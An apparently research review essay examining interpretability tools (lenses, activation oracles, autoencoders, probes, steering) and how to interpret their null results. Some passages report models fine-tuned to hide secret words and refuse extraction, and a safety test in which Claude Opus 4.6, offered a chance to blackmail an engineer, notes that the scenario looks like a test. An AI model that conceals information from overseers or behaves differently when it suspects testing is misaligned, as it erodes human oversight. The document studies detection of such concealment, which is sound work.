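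This comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers scaled all edits to the same length, which enlarges a component with 6–7% of the variance nearly four times as much as the remainder. The lens directions are also defined by their effect on the model's output, so it isn't surprising that they change it.

Their experiment on two-step questions avoids the second problem because the edited concept is an intermediate step, not the answer. Swapping the J-space component of that step changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later computation that moved the concept into the J-space component.

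A model can also use information that never shows up in the lens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks the line at about the right place, which requires keeping track of the line's length. In one such passage, the lens listed no numbers anywhere in the prompt, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties along the lens directions didn't move the line break. But when the researchers asked the model for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. Eleven passages showed the same pattern.

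A model may still be using a concept for a routine task even if the concept is missing from the lens's output. A concept can also appear there without affecting the task. For a Spanish passage, the lens listed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

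Anthropic asked an outside reviewer to assess the work, and the reviewer reproduced several of the experiments on a Qwen model. The reviewer considers the lens useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. This measure is partly unfair, since a lens that lists intermediate concepts should be worse at naming the next token. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens one to five places further ahead, which it should be good at predicting. GPT-2 is a small model on which the logit lens works unusually well, so the failure may not extend to larger models. Still, researchers should check the lens on known concepts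 in the model they are studying before drawing conclusions from a concept it doesn't show.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose states it should read. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, they add each hidden state $v$ to the state $h$ at its placeholder:

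$$h \leftarrow h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v$ but discards its length, so any information in the length is absent for this reader. An untrained oracle is a graft with a question attached, like those of Ghandeharioun and colleagues.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Claude models on about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answered questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model receives), answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or reproduced up to 20 tokens that came before or after the states it received.

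They then tested the oracles on models with secrets, including 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to give clues to a word without saying it. The oracle's training data included no states from fine-tuned models. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

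All 20 models had learned their words well enough to give clues, but the oracle identified the word only 21% of the time. That is impressive for such an indirect test, but it means a wrong answer is almost no evidence that the information is absent. Karvonen and colleagues note that they didn't train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

### Natural language autoencoders

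An oracle learns from questions with known answers, which restricts its training to things researchers can label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this restriction by training two models together. A verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Together they minimise

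$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{h}\,\mathbb E_{z}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt state. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on another Claude model's summaries of the source texts. They also penalised large departures from the verbalizer's starting behaviour. Without the initial training, some runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstruction.

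They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The initial training brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the full training to 0.6–0.8.

A description can score high and still omit something important. One that scores 0.7 could leave out every feature in the remaining 30% of the variance. In the earlier example with two coordinates, omitting the small but easily read feature B from every description would lower an autoencoder's score by at most 0.0016. Training rewards describing the features that change the state most, which may not be the ones the model uses.

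Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions also contain many false claims, and that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true.

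The reconstruction objective may encourage such errors. Deleting a false claim from a description hurt the reconstruction less than deleting a true one, but deleting a false claim related to the text hurt it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, can still help bring the reconstruction into the right region of the space.

Despite the errors, the descriptions capture some information that the model uses. For a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of the hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

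The clearest false negative comes from a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. In many runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario looked like a test. This awareness appeared less often in the descriptions than in the written reasoning, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But it was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark. The absence of a theme from the description of a single token is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it.

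Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar dependence on position with the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open models. They gave each model single words, then added and subtracted the hidden states, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". With hidden states from the word's own token, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, which in this example is "queen". At the token for the speaker's role, two places after the message, no description from any of the four autoencoders mentioned any of the words, so someone who tested only that token would have got a null result in every model. At the newline that followed, the signal returned only for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

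### When an oracle learns not to report a concept

The failures so far could be due to weak signals or imperfect training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found a more specific failure when they asked whether training an oracle on a model's own hidden states makes it better at reading that model.

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, while strict copies also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. The researchers then trained several oracles on the same tasks, changing only which model supplied the hidden states. They gave each oracle hidden states from the copies and asked for the secret word. The table shows the results for cooperative copies fine-tuned only on the guessing game.

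| Hidden states used to train the oracle | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| From the unmodified model | 94% | 99% |
| From a copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| From a copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training the oracle on any fine-tuned copy lowered its accuracy at naming the secret word by 23 percentage points, and training it on a copy with the same word lowered it by another 36. The oracle trained on the same word did worst, although its training should have suited it best to reading its model. With strict copies, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

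The base oracle, trained on the unmodified model, is a positive control. It named the word in 94% of cases from the same kinds of states, so the 35% can't be due to missing information.

Another experiment used a copy that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The table shows the average probability that each oracle assigned to the two words when the copy was giving hints.

| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
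| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a "leaf" copy | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a "moon" copy | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Bersia and Gaintseva write that the "moon" oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but in the numbers they report, "moon" has the higher probability. Comparison with the base oracle better supports their conclusion that the blind spot depends on the word used in the oracle's training, even when the same hidden states carry both words. The "leaf" oracle reduced the probability of "leaf" by 82% and that of "moon" by 25%. The "moon" oracle reduced the probability of "moon" by 55% and slightly raised that of "leaf".

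### Where the word gets lost

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the oracle still represents the secret word internally but fails to output it. Linear probes on the oracle's own states at layer 33 identified the word about 93% of the time after hints, where chance is 20%. But in the logit lens readout of those states, the median rank of "leaf" fell from 3 in the base oracle to 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle.

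The probe result is weaker than it looks because the probes used an average over the tokens of the oracle's answer, so they could learn from the answer itself. If an oracle consistently answered "tree" for one secret word and "ocean" for another, a probe could identify the secret from those wrong answers. The probe accuracy at layer 4 suggests that this happened. It was 98% for the "leaf" oracle, although Bersia and Gaintseva describe adding the hidden states at layer 18. If that description is right, information from those states could have reached layer 4 only through the text that the oracle had already written.

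Another problem is that states from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well by recognising the copy instead of the word. The paper acknowledges this for its probes on the copies' own states. Those probes were over 98% accurate even on unrelated prompts such as arithmetic questions. Probes trained on one version of a copy and tested on another also did well, which is better evidence, but the versions had learned from overlapping sets of clues.

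An intervention gives more direct evidence about where the failure arises. Fine-tuning had added a small set of weights to every layer of the oracle. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed them from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the secret word rose 1.5 to 3 times. For "flag" it went from 0.25 to 0.73, and for "leaf" from 0.14 to 0.29. Removing the added weights from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 sets of states, but the probability rose for all five words when the weights were removed from layers 18 to 23.

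Bersia and Gaintseva propose that the oracle learns not to report a concept that is always present during its training. This is plausible because every state from a "leaf" copy may carry some trace of "leaf", but the correct answers in the training data concern other things, such as the sentiment of a review. An oracle that answered "leaf" whenever it detected the trace would nearly always be wrong, so training should discourage that answer. They don't test this explanation directly, but they could add training questions whose correct answer is "leaf" and see whether the blind spot disappears.

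The oracle's confidence would not have revealed the problem. For strict copies giving hints, prediction entropy averaged 3.8 nats for the base oracle but 0.9 nats for oracles trained on the same word.

### Answers that do not come from the hidden state

The opposite error is also possible, because a describer may give the right answer without reading it from the hidden state. It may recover the source text from the state and work out the answer from that, or draw on general knowledge. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one on the Othello-GPT team) examined whether describers convey privileged information, meaning information from the model's internals that the input text doesn't provide.

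As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the test uses models fine-tuned on biographies of invented people. The source prompt contains only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the describer has to state that person's favourite food or country of origin. The describer can't answer by recovering the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. In the 2025 study, describers did only slightly better than chance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

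Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people. They used oracles trained on the original models, which had never learned the biographies, so the oracles couldn't supply the facts from their own weights. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles evidently read some information from the hidden states, though usually not enough to answer the question.

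The oracles may have scored low because the information was not readily available in the hidden states. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the biographies but were near chance on yes-or-no versions. A model might retrieve a person's favourite food only when a question asks for it. If so, the state at the name would not yet hold the answer in a usable form. On a related dataset from the 2025 study, linear probes reached only 25%.

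The same concern applies to secret words. A clue such as "it falls from trees in autumn" gives away "leaf", so an oracle that recovered the clue could guess the word. Bersia and Gaintseva controlled for this by forcing neutral replies such as "I understand". The base oracle's average probability for "leaf" fell from 0.63 after hints to 0.31 after neutral replies, so the hints helped but weren't the oracle's only source of information about the word.

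Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide a stricter control. They fine-tuned copies of a model to hide different secret words, then subtracted the original model's hidden states from each copy's on the same text. An autoencoder trained only on the original model described the difference. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the text was identical for every secret word. The descriptions still included the correct word for most copies, and the autoencoder could only have got it from the difference in hidden states.

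Their experiment with word combinations also tests for guessing by association. A describer given the state of "woman" might produce "queen" just because the words are related. In combinations where the added word's state alone (here, "woman") never produced the expected word, the combined state still produced it in 77–82% of descriptions.

Both kinds of result come from favourable cases. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, although the secret-word models they tested were fine-tuned on 90% ordinary chat data to reduce this effect. Success with such models shows that describers can convey privileged information, but not how often they would detect a less prominent feature of an ordinary model.

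### How the limits of describers differ from those of probes

Training a probe on a large sample searches a class of readers for one that can predict the property, so a failure is evidence about the class. A failed description is evidence about only one set of weights, which nobody trained for that property. For example, the base oracle could read a word that the "leaf" oracle did not report, although the two have the same architecture. By the definition of usable information, the word was encoded relative to the class that contains both oracles.

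Checking a describer is also harder. A planted signal can show how large an effect must be for a probing procedure to detect it. But a control for an oracle has to use the concept in question, because success on one concept doesn't guarantee that the oracle can report another. The "leaf" oracle, for example, still gave "moon" most of its usual probability.

An ordinary oracle might have the same kind of blind spots for anything always present in the unmodified model's states, such as the fact that the model is acting as an assistant. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment couldn't reveal these blind spots because it used the base oracle as the standard of comparison.

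A probe doesn't need a word for what it detects, either. To look for line length, a researcher can label each state with the number of characters so far and fit a regression. The Jacobian lens needs a token for the feature, and an autoencoder reveals the feature only if it appears in a description of fewer than 500 tokens. But describers can suggest a property that nobody had thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

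Oracles' false positives also need different controls. Control tasks test for memorisation during training, but an oracle is already trained and has a language model's general knowledge. The question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations around a cue in the question. One way to measure this is to ask the same question about hidden states from unrelated texts. If the oracle gives the same answer just as often, its answer is no evidence about the original state.

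## Features that can be read but not steered, and the reverse

In several 2026 studies, researchers tested what they took to be the same feature with both a reader and an edit, and got opposite results. In most of these cases, the two tests measured different things.

### Errors that a probe detects and steering does not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for signs of one type of mistake. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, ten times. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong responses of over 200 tokens "overthinking". Nearly all wrong responses were that long, so the label in effect means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right.

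A linear probe on the last token of the response told overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is ordinary accuracy, although Liu's abstract calls it balanced accuracy, and always guessing "not overthinking" would have scored 66.7%. The probe recognised 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 62.3%. Another probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

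Liu then tried to correct the errors by steering the model on 1,273 test questions. None of the 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength reliably improved accuracy. Directions matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4. A direction shared by all types of error lowered it by 12.1 points.

The model may still use the signal despite these results. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. (Liu calls this edit LEACE in the abstract, but it is a simpler projection along the difference between averages.) When Liu reran three steering conditions, the edits changed 38–56% of the answers but didn't make them more accurate.

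Liu limits the conclusion to fixed linear edits. A small network trained to compute a different change for each hidden state did slightly better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points from a baseline of 66.8%. Some of this gain may be variation between runs, because the unedited model scored 68.9% in another comparison on the same questions.

Timing may partly explain why the probe could detect mistakes that steering did not reliably correct. The probe read the state after the model had finished its response. At the end of the question, a probe scored only 54.4%, where chance was 50%. The later signal could be a consequence of the mistake, in which case changing it would not undo the mistake. Liu also steered with directions taken from the end of the question, again without a reliable gain, but the signal there was barely detectable.

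Liu prefers another explanation, that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs to answer correctly. About 88% of the overthinking direction (by squared length) lay along the average of three error directions, compared with 0.1% of a direction that controls refusal. This comparison is unfair because the average included the overthinking direction but not the refusal direction. Almost any random direction in 4,096 dimensions would also overlap with the average by less than 1%. When Liu added the refusal direction to the average, the overlaps were 66.5% for overthinking and 14.9% for refusal, a much smaller difference.

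The refusal direction also served as a positive control. On 50 borderline prompts, the most effective setting raised the number of refusals from 4 to 9, while steering the opposite way left it between 3 and 5. This shows that the steering code worked. But the control used strengths of 2 to 6 in layers 26–28, while the tests on medical questions used strengths of 0.5 to 3, mostly around layer 16. Refusing is also a simpler change than repairing a long argument. Liu also tried a truthfulness direction on a different multiple-choice test, but no setting produced a significant gain. The study therefore has no positive control in which this kind of steering makes answers more accurate. It shows that one family of edits failed to correct the errors, but it doesn't show that the signal is unused.

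### A constraint that patching restores in only one model

Asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many language models answer "walk", even though the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) collects 100 such scenarios. Each has a version in which the constraint applies but is unstated, one in which it no longer applies, and one that states it.

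They tested separately whether the model knew the constraint, whether that knowledge reached the decision, and whether a patch could repair a failure. To test for knowledge, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token to detect whether the unstated constraint applied. To test whether the knowledge reached the decision, they correlated the probe's output with the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one. To test repair, they copied the last token's state from the explicit version into the other two, at the layer where the probe did best.

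| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Routing correlation | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Change in log-odds after the patch, constraint applies | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Change in log-odds after the patch, constraint removed | −0.84 | +0.03 |

The patch multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 in Qwen when the constraint applied, but had no measurable effect in GPT-OSS. Li and colleagues conclude that such failures are a problem of routing rather than knowledge, and regard GPT-OSS as the clearest example. Yet GPT-OSS had a higher routing correlation than Qwen, so this measure did not predict which model the patch would repair.

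The failed patch is weak evidence that GPT-OSS doesn't use the constraint. Li and colleagues patched one token at one layer and acknowledge that a wider edit might work. Their measure also seems insensitive in this model. When the constraint was removed, GPT-OSS's written answers were right 86.8% of the time, but the average log-odds at the end of the prompt were only 0.05, which is almost no preference. GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning before answering, so its scores at the end of the prompt may not predict its final answer well. Li and colleagues also don't report the log-odds in the unedited explicit run, which are needed to interpret the −0.07 because they show how much there was to transfer.

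The evidence for knowledge is also incomplete. The probe learned to distinguish two versions of each scenario that differed in wording, so it may have detected the wording instead. In GPT-OSS, its accuracy was already 87.5% at layer 4, close to its peak, which would be expected if it relied on words that reveal the removed constraint. A probe trained only on the words of the prompt would show how much of this accuracy the wording can explain.

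Qwen's result is stronger. The state copied from the explicit prompt carried something that changed the decision. It probably wasn't a finished answer, because that should have shifted the decision just as much on prompts without the constraint. But the explicit prompt states the constraint, so the result doesn't show that the original state already encoded the constraint and the model failed to use it.

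### Splitting a probe's direction into parts

An edit can also fail because it targets the wrong part of a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A truth direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to split this direction into latents. They ranked the latents by their alignment with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes. They also ranked the latents by the gradient of the model's output, which measures how strongly the difference between the logits of "True" and "False" responds to a small change in each latent. Only 2 latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

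The next step was to remove sets of 16 latents from the hidden states and count how many answers changed.

| What was removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

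Tiwari and colleagues conclude that many features with a large weight in the probe mainly affect the probe's output and have little effect on behaviour. In a related test, latents that ranked high for the probe but not for the model shifted the probe's output by 0.24 and changed about 6% of answers. That effect is small but about six times that of random latents, so these features do have some influence on the model's answers. The gap between shared and probe-only latents was narrower on held-out statements, where the shared latents changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

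The top row of the table limits the conclusion further. Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents in that row by combining alignment with how active each latent was. These latents shifted the probe most and also changed the most answers. Alignment was a poor guide to behaviour when used on its own, without accounting for activity.

Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model's output depends on it, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to judge truth. Before any edit, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing latents high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. A general push towards the word "False" would produce the same pattern.

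### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

The reverse mismatch appears with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) subtracted the average state without examples from the average state after five examples of a task, such as matching countries with their capitals. Nadaf then added a multiple of the difference to the state at the last token of a new prompt.

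Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, 72 combinations in all. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of inputs. Steering worked where the lens failed in 10 combinations, and the reverse happened in 3. The most striking gap was for capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. With the best prompt wording, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens found at most 5.6% of the capitals at any layer.

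This doesn't show that steering can control a feature the hidden states don't contain, because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector, and the two tests had different targets. The lens could succeed only if the answer, such as "Paris", was present, while the vector supplied the task, roughly "name the capital". At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so a failure at every layer includes a failure to predict the answer. Without steering or examples, Llama gave the right capital only 8% of the time. Steering raised that rate.

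Nadaf's other results support this reading. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy produced mostly unrelated tokens when passed through the model's output step. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers. If so, a test for the answer doesn't show whether the instruction was readable.

Scoring may also account for part of the gap. The steering score accepted a capital anywhere in the first five tokens the model wrote, whereas the lens covered only the next token. When Nadaf applied the lens during steered runs, the answer for capitals in Llama was still among the top ten tokens at most 7.8% of the time. If that figure includes the last layer, the model can seldom have started its reply with the token Nadaf was checking for.

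### How many gaps other readers close

Nadaf tried two more readers on the unsteered states. The first was a tuned lens, which learns to convert each layer's states into the form of the final layer before applying the output step. It closed 1 of 14 gaps, though Nadaf counts 10 gaps elsewhere in the paper. The usual tuned lens can rotate the states, but Nadaf's version could only rescale each coordinate and add a constant. This restriction makes its failures weaker evidence that nothing is there, because a more limited reader will miss more. Nadaf argues the opposite.

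The second reader was a nonlinear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to predict the answer and tested on held-out inputs. Nadaf trained a control network on shuffled answers and required the probe to beat it by at least five percentage points. The probe closed 5 of 10 gaps, including the one the tuned lens had closed. For Llama's capitals, the right answer was in the probe's top ten 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the control.

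Nadaf's conclusion describes the five remaining gaps as "a genuine absence of decodable information". Three of them concern the colours of objects, where the test could hardly have succeeded. The task has only about eight colours, so a network that always lists all of them will nearly always include the right one in its top ten. The control networks scored between 88.2% and 98.5%, and at the top of that range a score five points higher was impossible.

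The other two gaps are the first letters of words in Llama, where the nonlinear probe scored 33.1% and its control 30.9%, and synonyms in Mistral, where they scored 4.9% and 4.2%. These are ordinary null results, but the probe was not very sensitive. The logit lens succeeded in 61 of the 72 combinations, and by Nadaf's own criteria the probe succeeded in only 20 of those 61. For past tenses in Mistral, the lens found the answer for every verb, while the probe found it for none.

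The way Nadaf split the data probably explains this. Each task had fewer than 100 inputs, and none of the test inputs appeared in training. If "walk" is in the test set, the probe may never have seen "walked" as a correct answer, so it had no chance to learn to produce it. (This makes the probe's success on unseen capitals puzzling, unless many of them begin with the same token.)

The results therefore don't justify the word "absence". They show that three readers failed to find the answer at the last token of unsteered prompts, in five combinations of task and model. One reader couldn't correct a rotation, and another missed most of what the logit lens could find. Nadaf acknowledges that a larger probe might recover more. The failure may come from the reader and not the state, just as one activation oracle couldn't name a secret word that another could.

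### Which test comes first

These mismatches have led researchers to disagree about what counts as evidence. On one side, Tiwari and colleagues hold that only an intervention can show that a feature is causally relevant. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, would require causal control for any claim about a model's mechanism.

Walsh and Barkett studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risks after a paper loss than after a realized one. They asked Gemma 3 4B to make bets and investment choices after paper and realized gains and losses. A direction at layer 18 distinguished realized from paper outcomes, ranking 91.1% of validation pairs correctly and 80.6% of pairs among the prompts used to test behaviour. Steering along this direction hardly affected the bets. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly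 whichever way they steered.

Walsh and Barkett argue that a weak edit can't explain this result, because pushing in opposite directions should then have had opposite effects. But an edit too weak to matter would leave only noise, which need not reverse when the direction does. Their positive control was also weak. When they asked the model to label each scenario as realised or paper, steering raised the share of "realised" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%. Without steering, the model's labels were right only 52% of the time, so this task could hardly confirm that the edit had changed what the model took the scenario to be.

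The direction may also have had little to control. In Walsh and Barkett's data from 25 models, realised losses led to larger bets, the opposite of the human pattern. They limit their null result to one model, one layer and edits at the last token, so it doesn't show that Gemma never uses the feature.

By contrast, Li and colleagues treat an accurate probe as evidence that a model knows the constraint, even when patching fails. Liu makes the more modest claim that a decodable signal is useful even if no edit can exploit it. Liu used a probe for correctness to discard the 40% of answers it rated least likely to be right. Accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

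None of these authors defends the strongest version of the first position, that only intervention can show what a model represents. Walsh and Barkett themselves rely on the readout alone when they say that Gemma encodes whether an outcome is realised. The strong version does appear when someone infers from a failed edit that the information is missing, as Lincroft and colleagues do in their remark about unchanged outputs.

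These cases count against inferring from a failed edit that the information is absent. Liu's 29 steering attempts failed, but the hidden states still helped screen the answers. In the birth-year experiment, editing along one direction had no effect, but editing the same states along another direction worked. A successful edit doesn't prove what the unedited state represents either, since Nadaf's vectors worked by adding something the prompt lacked.

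The second position is right if "represents" means "encodes". But "knows" suggests that the model has worked out the constraint and could act on it, which an accurate probe doesn't establish. Nadaf's colour probes had the right colour in their top ten at least 82% of the time in all six models, but the networks trained on shuffled answers did better.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what it means for a model to "represent" or "know" something. Some researchers use these words for whatever a probe can read, while others ask for evidence that the information affects behaviour. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the case of GPT-OSS, because the probe may have read the wording of the prompts and the patch was scored before the model had begun to reason.

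## A procedure for telling absence from low prominence

The failed patch in GPT-OSS was hard to interpret partly because nobody had measured how small an effect it could detect. A null result is informative only if the test would probably have found the signal had it been there. Researchers can measure that probability, called the test's sensitivity, before they draw a conclusion.

### What a null result does to the odds

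Suppose a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% is used in 1,000 experiments, half on hidden states that carry a signal and half on states that don't. It gives a null result in 475 of the 500 cases without a signal. If its sensitivity is 30%, it also misses the signal in 350 of the 500 cases with one. So 350 of the 825 null results come from states that carry the signal, and a null result lowers the probability that the signal is present only from 50% to 42%.

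For a prior probability $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $a$, the calculation is

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{null}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$ and $a = 0.05$, the two cases are

$$s=0.30:\ \frac{0.35}{0.35+0.475}=0.42, \qquad s=0.95:\ \frac{0.025}{0.025+0.475}=0.05.$$

The conclusion also depends on the prior. If a researcher starts out 90% sure that the signal is present, a null result from the test with 95% sensitivity still leaves a 32% probability that it is. "Present" has to mean that the signal is above a stated strength for stated readers. The last state of a prompt almost always determines the whole prompt, so without that definition the prior is close to 100% and no experiment can lower it much.

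Researchers rarely measure sensitivity, but *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did so for an ablation test. It removed sparse-autoencoder latents from Pythia models and checked whether the models got worse at predicting the token associated with each latent. The test detected its positive control 79% of the time in one setting and every time in another. In two other settings, the control did not work properly. At 79% sensitivity, a null result lowers a prior of 50% to 18%.

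Five independent null results from the test with 30% sensitivity would also lower the probability to 18%. But repeated tests are seldom independent. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering corrected no false answers in any of 42 combinations of model and steering strength. Every edit followed a probe's direction at a single layer and token, so one flaw in that design could explain all 42 failures. The paper lists a badly calibrated edit as one possible explanation.

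### The steps in order

The procedure starts with the test that gave the null result and moves on to more sensitive ones.

1. Write down the feature, the token and layer, the class of readers, the output to measure and the smallest effect worth detecting. Set aside test data.
2. Run a positive control through the same code.
3. Plant the feature at graded strengths and find the weakest signal that the test detects reliably.
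4. Vary the layer, the token, the receiving prompt and the size of the edit. Choose among the variants on one set of examples and test on another.
5. Fit probes of rising capacity, with control tasks and learning curves.
6. Train a receiving prompt, then train another on shuffled states as its control.
7. Report a bound on the signal or effect that could have gone undetected.

If step 5 or 6 succeeds and clearly beats its control, the state encodes the feature, but only an edit can test whether the model uses it.

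Published work already follows most of these steps. The closest overall match is the checklist in Reblitz-Richardson's *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026). It calls for positive controls, a calculation of the smallest detectable effect before any large run, and a comparison of layers. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) fixed the site and the decision rules before looking at the test results. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) planted signals and compared readers of different capacity.

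The order of the steps and the retraining of the receiving prompt on shuffled states are a synthesis of this work, not an established protocol. The nearest precedents for the retraining step swap states or outputs but don't retrain the prompt.

### Positive controls

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue that a failed test can't be interpreted until someone shows that the test can be passed. Their strict test had rejected a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in a Qwen model. They then applied the same kind of test to steering from English into French, and the steering passed in both a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. The earlier rejection therefore can't be explained by the test being impossible to pass.

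A failed positive control is also useful. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a given direction lay within a subspace built from moral concepts, at the last token before OLMo-3's reply. Directions known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but random directions scored as high as 0.56. States at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so almost any two directions overlap. A low score for another direction at that token would not have been evidence that it was unrelated to morality.

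Most positive controls are easier to detect than the feature in question. In a physiology example from *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), an analysis of individual people returned a null result, and its positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The refusal control in the medical steering study has the same weakness.

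### Planted signals

Planting a signal at several strengths shows how strong it must be before it is detected. Chemists do something similar with samples of known concentration. *Metric Hub* (2026) explains that they define the limit of detection as the average reading of a blank sample plus a multiple, typically three, of the standard deviation of readings from a weak sample. Here, hidden states that lack the feature serve as the blanks.

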